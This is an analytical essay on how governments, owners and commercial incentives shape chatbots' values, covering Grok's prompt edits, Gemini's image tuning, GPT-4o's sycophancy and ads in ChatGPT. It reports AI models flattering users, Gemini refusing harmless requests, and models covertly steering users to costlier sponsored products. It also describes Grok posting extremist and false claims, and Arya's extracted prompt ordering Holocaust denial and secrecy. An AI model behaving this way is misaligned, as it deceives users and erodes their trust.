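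It is unclear whether the human choices behind an AI model make every sentence it produces someone's message. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the related question of whether a person with free speech rights has made the choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

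Courts may not have to treat all of a model's answers alike. A written instruction to describe immigration sympathetically is clearly a human choice about what to express, while a court citation the model invented is not a view anyone meant to communicate. Users also have their own right to receive information, which could limit government control even if courts decided the developer was not speaking.

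The FTC's proposed disclosure raises a separate problem. The government can often require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, so a developer might have to state what data it used. But if it had to announce that its model puts ideology before accuracy, it would be admitting to something disputed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a duty to publish system prompts is more likely to survive in court, because the text already exists and the company would not have to characterise its own beliefs.

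### Steering that a government demands

Applied consistently, the FTC's theory would also cover steering that a government demands. Szóka and colleagues point out that the FTC calls a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant". The agency names public pressure over politically sensitive answers as one possible motive, according to Steptoe, and does not accept compliance with state law as an excuse.

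Suppose Google had responded to Bailey's letter by secretly training Gemini to rank Trump higher. Every step of the Commission's argument would apply, because users would have expected the model's best answer and received one adjusted to satisfy an official. The argument would apply equally if the White House had made the demand, because a president can't change the FTC Act by request or executive order, though Congress could by passing a law that required the adjustment. An agency that orders a special version for its own staff wouldn't be deceived, because it knows what it asked for.

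Enforcement is the main obstacle. Users can't sue under Section 5, so the FTC would have to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the draft as a way to advance one of Trump's goals. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that he has also used the agency's powers to address other conservative grievances. Under Ferguson, the FTC is unlikely to sue a developer for doing what the president wanted.

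Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF already see unequal treatment. They list several changes to Grok that seem to fit the Commission's theory. After one of them, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The groups stated in July 2026 that the FTC had taken no action against xAI, and they contrast this with the government's measures against Anthropic. That comparison is weaker evidence about the FTC, because those measures came mainly from the president and the Pentagon.

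State officials could apply the theory even if the FTC did not, because states have their own laws against deceptive practices. Bailey relied on Missouri's. A Democratic attorney general could use the same argument against a developer that had quietly softened its answers to please the White House, and the developer would have the same First Amendment defence as it would against Bailey. The developer could avoid the charge of deception by telling users what the official demanded and what it changed in response. That notice would also give users the kind of evidence the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

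## Owners and developers who set a model's views

People inside an AI company can change a chatbot's answers directly, while officials who dislike those answers have to persuade, pay or threaten the company. An employee with access to the system prompt can make a change in minutes, the team that runs post-training can make one in the next version of the model, and an owner can order either. These changes don't need outside approval, and outsiders may not learn of them unless the company publishes them.

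When an owner decides what views a model should express, that is value-setting rather than pressure, because the owner has the power to make the decision. Pressure may still influence the decision, for example when users complain to an owner who then changes the model. Google and xAI are two well-documented cases. Google staff chose a default for everyone and misjudged where it applied. xAI's changes often followed complaints from the company's owner, Elon Musk.

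### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Within three weeks, many people were outraged by its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). The White House later cited pictures of popes and Founding Fathers, apparently from the same episode, in its order against "woke AI".

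Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

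The first fault could come from a rule that varies race whenever the user hasn't specified it. Such a rule works well for a request for "football players" but badly for "German soldiers in 1943", where the historical setting already implies the soldiers' race. Google did not publish the tuning, so outsiders can't check whether its rule worked this way.

Google stopped its model from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a staff note reviewed by NPR (2024) that some responses had "shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines and better checks before launch. In August 2024 Google began restoring the feature with a newer image model, starting with paying users.

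The failure was an engineering mistake, as Raghavan said, but the decision to show a range of people was also a value judgement. It was defensible, because an image generator has to draw somebody when the user doesn't say whom, and always drawing the same kind of person is also a choice. Nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone outside the company asked for the tuning. Users noticed it because the pictures looked absurd, but they would have found a similar adjustment to text about immigration much harder to spot.

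### Grok's prompts in 2025

Grok is a chatbot with an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag it in a post to get a public reply. xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's answers by editing the system prompt.

In February 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt to stop Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company admitted the change, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and removed the instruction.

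In tests in April, after the repair, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for more openness about these controls, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point". Fine-tuning would explain the result, but so might different search results or a routine update.

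xAI said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone edited the prompt for Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, a dog and business software. Courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute that such a genocide is happening, but Musk had promoted similar claims.

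xAI called the edit unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or release the wording of the instruction.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the temporary prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own account of its prompt, which may be wrong. By 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects again.

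In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. In July he objected when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

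Around the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That weekend Grok also claimed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and influence its content with progressive ideologies. In an earlier answer on the subject, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control, according to an NBC News comparison cited in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*.

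On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In another thread it tagged an X account and claimed to identify a woman in a video as a "radical leftist" celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the account appears to have no connection to the woman and that the video seems to have been online since 2021. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

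Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Through a series of experiments, staff traced the behaviour to three of them:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
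- it should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- it should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

These instructions led Grok to write extremist posts when it replied in a thread full of them. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

This explanation probably accounts for much of what happened on 8 July, but not for the reply about Hollywood, which Grok posted before the update. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that the line about offending people does not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. The company was running Grok on unpublished instructions two months after it promised that the public could review every change.

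Willison also passes on an objection from Ian Bicking, who argues that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to push in that direction, and deleting three lines from the prompt would fix only part of the problem.

xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views before answering questions on contested subjects. Two days after its release on 9 July, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict before it answered "Israel". In another user's test, 54 of the 64 citations in an answer on the conflict concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The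 Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok ran such searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

The system prompt Willison obtained did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok had learned that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide for its answers. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It also instructed Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

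The behaviour was inconsistent. When one user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". It gave Willison a long comparison of both sides when he asked whom "one" should support. Still, the episode shows that an owner can influence a model's answers without giving any instruction, because he is famous, posts constantly and owns the company.

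### Testing what the prompts changed

xAI's decision to publish its prompts let outsiders run an experiment that is impossible with Google's image tuning. Reporters at the *New York Times* put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. They used the API, the connection through which developers build a model into their own products, because it let them choose the prompt.

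When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to pick a side under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the early July prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* also reports that a version for businesses, which runs without these political instructions, answered the questions much more neutrally, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini.

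By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times*, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

Few other cases connect an owner's wishes to a model's answers this closely. Musk's complaints and promises are public, the prompts are dated, and the reporters could change the prompt and see the answers change. The experiment can't show that Musk dictated any particular line, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that his role in the July change was unclear. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since Musk complained about Grok's answer on political violence after a user on X criticised Grok for being too progressive.

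### Why a model sold as conservative can still lean left

xAI has since made Grok's politics a selling point. In March 2026 a spokesperson promoted Grok 4.20 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk shared screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when someone asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude ended up at "yes" and Gemini called the answer complex. The same month, X was investigating racist posts that Grok had produced in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

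A few yes-or-no answers chosen by the seller are weak evidence of a model's other views, most of which come from its training. Developers pretrain on much of the same public web, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every open training set they examined. Adding a conservative instruction mainly changes a model's answers on the subjects the instruction covers. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to distrust the media and tolerate politically incorrect claims, but neither instruction covered abortion. If pretraining sets a model's starting point, Grok without its political instructions should resemble its rivals, and the *Times* found that it did.

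A model can also pick up values from a rival model's answers. The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and some developers deliberately train on a stronger model's answers because that costs less than paying people to write them. In December 2023 Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy. Babuschkin explained that xAI had accidentally picked up some of ChatGPT's output from the web during training. The refusal was easy to trace because it named OpenAI, but Grok could pick up ChatGPT's way of discussing abortion or discrimination in the same way, and that would be harder to trace.

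Some answers that annoy a conservative owner may also just be accurate. Several studies support the answer about right-wing violence that Musk objected to. A developer that trains a model to avoid such findings can't also claim to put truth first. Nobody outside xAI can say how much each of these causes contributes, because the company doesn't publish Grok's training data.

Other developers are more openly ideological. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, offers a chatbot called Arya. In 2024 users got Arya to reveal its system prompt, which instructed it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. The prompt also instructed Arya to keep these instructions secret. Gab's users can expect a right-wing slant, so in one respect Arya is less misleading than a slanted model presented as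 neutral. But knowing about the slant doesn't help users identify which statements are false, and Holocaust denial is false even when a user asks for it. Even a small company can afford this approach, because it can add such a prompt to a model that somebody else trained.

### Do models reflect their creators?

Outsiders have seen the instructions given to Grok and Arya, but for most models researchers can only compare answers. The largest comparison of models by origin is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, which covers 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the paper has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

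The team asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They avoided asking models for their opinions directly because the answers can change with small differences in wording. They then pasted each description into a new conversation with the same model and asked how the description's writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the ratings over 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for minority groups.

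The biggest difference, which explained 54.7% of the variation, ran broadly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more highly.

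One weakness is that each model graded its own descriptions. Two models could write equally warm accounts of Snowden and still get different scores because one detects praise more readily. Using a single judge for all the descriptions would have prevented this, but it would have introduced the judge's biases.

The study does not show that creators imposed their ideology on their models, although its title could suggest this. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the models' viewpoints match "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views, but the study did not measure the creators' actual views. Buyl and colleagues also state that they did not try to identify causes, and at least four are possible.

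| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Text available in each language | The same model changes its ratings with the language | It does. People hostile to mainland China did better in English than in Chinese |
| National law | Models from one country share a lean | Chinese models do in part, but Alibaba's and Baidu's differ from each other |
| Intended customers | Models for the home market differ from models for export | Baidu's favours China and Russia more, and Alibaba's favours the United States and Europe more |
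| Creators' politics | Companies with opposed politics build opposed models | Gemini and Grok differ sharply, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resemble Grok |

Buyl and colleagues argue that language can't be the whole explanation, because models also differ by region. That is probably right, but the effects of language and region are hard to separate when each model answers only in the languages it supports. A regional average may partly reflect a different mix of languages. A model's lean could also reflect the government's views rather than its developers'. A Baidu engineer who admired Hong Kong's opposition would still have to build a chatbot that satisfied China's content rules.

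The American results fit least well with the strong conclusion that owners' politics determine a model's views. If that were true, Grok should have stood apart, but it was close to the models from Anthropic, a company that Trump later called "RADICAL LEFT". The study tested Grok 1.5, which predates the prompt changes of 2025, so a newer version might give a different result. The best evidence that deliberate design shapes a model's views may be Teuken, a German model built to reflect European values. It was an outlier at the progressive end when it answered in French and Spanish.

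In a test from October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two American models in the same language whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. National law and the language of the question can't explain a gap that large.

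A model can have a strong lean that its developer says it doesn't want, so these results don't show that both companies wanted them. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default, and it objected that the test used the API and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. The consumer apps refused to answer, although Parikh later got them to make largely similar choices with simple prompts.

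Web search may explain much of Grok's result. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, and its recommendations relied partly on conservative sources, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained added instructions that users couldn't see. Giving both models the same search results for each race could separate these influences. If the gap shrank, the choice of sources would explain much of it; if not, training or hidden instructions would be more likely causes.

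## User approval, advertising and paying customers

Elon Musk announced which of Grok's answers he wanted to change, but commercial incentives can change a model's values even when no one at the company has announced or formed a view about what those values should be. A developer wants people to like its chatbot, keep using it and pay for it. If it trains and selects models for these outcomes, it may also train in norms it never chose, such as agreeing with the user.

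### How approval becomes a norm

Suppose the score that preference training raises has two parts:

$$R = \text{quality} + \lambda \times \text{approval}$$

Quality is how highly careful reviewers rate an answer, approval is how much users like it, and $\lambda$ sets how much approval counts. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles online and asks for an opinion. Answer A, which points out that the plan depends on unrealistic sales, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. Answer B, which praises the user's courage and mentions the sales problem in passing, scores 0.6 and 0.9.

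If $\lambda$ is 0.2, A wins by 0.88 to 0.78, but if it is 0.5, B wins by 1.05 to 1.00. They tie at 0.4, and B wins at any higher value. Training repeats this kind of comparison over very many answers, and if answers like B keep winning, the model learns to praise first and criticise little. The developer has chosen only the value of $\lambda$ and can't easily predict its effect, because the value at which two answers tie differs for each pair.

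B can also start winning even if $\lambda$ stays the same. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 and a weight of 1 on quality, A wins. If other changes to the training reduce the weight on quality to 0.7, B wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

The resulting behaviour is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Sycophancy doesn't favour either political side. A sycophantic model might call a wealth tax fair when a supporter asks and unfair when an opponent asks. Its answers could then look balanced on average, even though each user heard only agreement.

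However, real raters don't always prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of answers that people had compared and rated. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user deserved agreement. The pressure to agree depended on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters, so a developer that checks only the average could miss it.

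### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much longer one that followed on 2 May.

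The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed the model's memory of past chats and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the example above, the company had given more weight to approval and relatively less to quality.

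OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

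OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease because users had responded well to it. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because it relied on the same sort of user approval that had helped cause the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as major ones.

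In an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback had "likely" amplified ChatGPT's shift towards flattery, which is a weaker claim than the common retelling that thumbs-up clicks caused it. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports training the same update without the new feedback signal, the obvious way to find out how much the signal contributed. The evidence that the update as a whole caused the behaviour is much stronger, because OpenAI compared the two versions and went back to the older one.

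### The protest when GPT-4o was withdrawn

User pressure became explicit in August 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. It advertised GPT-5 as less sycophantic and reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

Many upset users asked for GPT-4o back on Reddit, on X and in a public question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Some missed its writing style or had built their work around it, while others described losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to return it to paying subscribers, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 15 August OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

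Both the pressure and the response in this case are public, but it is less clear what the users wanted. They missed a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and a person can prefer a warm model without wanting it to agree with everything. Those who protested were also not a random sample of users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand because free users could no longer choose it.

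### Do people prefer a flattering model?

Experiments can separate agreement from the other things people liked about GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be at fault in every case. Eleven AI models, restricted to giving only a verdict, said the writer was not at fault in an average of 51% of cases.

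The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

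Participants who talked to the agreeable version about their own conflict rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at 62% and 28%. Yet in both experiments people rated the agreeable answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again, so a developer that relied on these ratings would choose the agreeable version.

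However, the alternative in these experiments was a model told to find fault, so people may have disliked being scolded more than they liked being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, which agreed, stayed neutral or challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third or so expected if people had no preference.

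Those who picked the agreeable version were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. So a majority preferred the flattering model, but mainly for companionship. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, which is a large group for a developer to ignore.

Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to one of these versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the agreeable version felt increasingly understood by it, but by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm.

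These results raise doubts about two of the remedies OpenAI proposed in April 2025. One was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but participants still rated the agreeable version as more helpful after three weeks. The downside appeared only when the researchers asked about other people, so a developer that asked only about the chatbot would have missed it. The other remedy was to let users choose between several personalities. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave people that choice, most chose the sycophantic option.

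### Advertisements beside an answer

Advertising adds a third party whose interests may differ from both the user's and the developer's. OpenAI had held back from it for some time, and Altman had warned that advertisements could erode trust. By January 2026, the company had more than $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments and reported annualised revenue of about $20 billion, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT*. That month, OpenAI announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), along with the worldwide expansion of Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

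OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test of advertisements that began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI then announced an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Adults on the free and Go plans see the advertisements, while subscribers to the more expensive plans don't. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

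OpenAI matches advertisements to the subject of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have interacted with. Someone who asks about recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit, labeled as sponsored and placed apart from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement but can't read the conversations. OpenAI does not allow advertisements near subjects such as health and politics, so a political party can't buy a place under a question about immigration.

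OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." If OpenAI keeps this promise, ads appear next to the model's answers without changing the model's values. Users can see who paid for an ad, ignore it or pay to avoid it. If advertisers could change the answers, they would have power over what the model recommends, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

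Advertising could still affect training indirectly. Suppose someone asks what to do about a broken toaster. One answer explains how to repair it, and the other compares five new ones. If a developer judged model updates by advertising revenue, it would tend to favour updates that produced the second answer, and over time the model would learn to treat buying as the normal solution, without any advertiser asking for this. OpenAI says it won't optimise for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience, which rules out the most direct version of this problem if the company keeps its word.

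OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders check whether its chatbot's answers are independent of advertising. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but trust is a poor test of independence. In *Ads that Talk Back*, participants who didn't know that a GPT-4o chatbot was inserting advertisements into its answers found it more helpful than a version without them.

A better check would compare ChatGPT's answers before and after advertisements arrive. OpenAI is introducing them country by country, so researchers could save the answers to a few hundred shopping questions in a country that doesn't have advertisements yet, then ask the same questions after the launch. If the advertisers' products became more common in the answers there but not in countries still without advertisements, the promise would be in doubt.

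### Advertisements inside an answer

Several experiments in 2026 tested what happens when someone tells a model to favour a sponsor. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book from a real catalogue. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

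| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

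The big increase came when the model argued for the books rather than just listing them first. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This result is awkward for regulators who rely on disclosure, but it doesn't show that the separate, labelled advertisements in ChatGPT are as persuasive, because the chatbot in the experiment recommended the labelled books itself.

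The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Most participants who had decided to keep their book instead of taking a dollar kept it even after learning about the promotion. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the sponsor's product was clearly a worse deal. The models acted as travel assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $699, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, even though the prompt didn't require them to favour the sponsor.

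*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a replication, found a simple defence. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but a gentle hint from the business had been enough to stop them. But users have to suspect a problem before asking for such a table, and Salvi and colleagues found that few people suspect one.

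Advertisements are harder to keep separate from a model's answers when the model shops for the user, because it reads the shop's pages, including their advertisements. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated shop. The model bought the best product for the user every time when there were no sponsored listings, and 63.3% of the time when there were. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored position raised the model's purchases of it from 0 in 60 attempts to 48. Nobody had told the model to favour the product, and OpenAI had no deal with the shop. A promise that advertisers can't influence a model's answers would therefore also need to cover the advertisements it reads on other companies' websites.

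### What business customers ask for

The travel company in Wu and colleagues' test was a business customer, and such customers can ask for more than individual users can. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt and can often keep a dated version of the model while the developer changes the consumer app. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments until April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which OpenAI still supplied to developers after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A company using that version would have avoided both the sycophantic update and the removal that users protested in August.

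Many businesses have reason to want a model that avoids controversy. A bank, for example, gains nothing if its assistant argues with customers about abortion. xAI leaves the public chatbot's political instructions out of its business version of Grok. It may do this because businesses asked for it, or just because it is easier to let customers write their own instructions.

This kind of caution is also a norm. If the developer trains it into the main model instead of limiting it to one customer, it affects every user, as a government agency's demands would. A student who wants to hear the best arguments about abortion would then get the cautious answer that a bank wanted.

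Developers also have to decide which instructions from a business a model should refuse. A supermarket's assistant that recommends the supermarket's own pasta misleads hardly anyone, because customers know whose shop they are in. But a travel assistant misleads travellers if it presents itself as working for them and follows a business's instruction to steer them to a flight at twice the price. They never agreed to the instruction, and they can't object because they don't know about it.

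### Meta's chatbot guidelines

Commercial goals can also enter a company's written rules. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

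The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed some statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, and false claims about real people if the chatbot added that the claims were untrue. The document set the limits of what was acceptable, and noted that the answers it allowed were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

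Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic conversations with children, Meta removed them and called them mistakes that contradicted its policies. The next day Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Later that month Meta announced that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

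The parts of the document that Reuters described do not mention profit. The link to commercial goals comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had criticised managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an obvious interest in keeping people engaged. The rule about children and Meta's decision to drop it under public scrutiny are well documented, but the claim that this commercial interest produced the rule rests on those sources and inference.

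People wrote and approved these norms, unlike the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but parents had no way of knowing about them until someone gave the document to a journalist.

### When customers reward accuracy

Developers can reply that customers punish bad models too. A chatbot that approves every business plan will eventually annoy people who want to know whether theirs would work. The best evidence for this is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people made a series of choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

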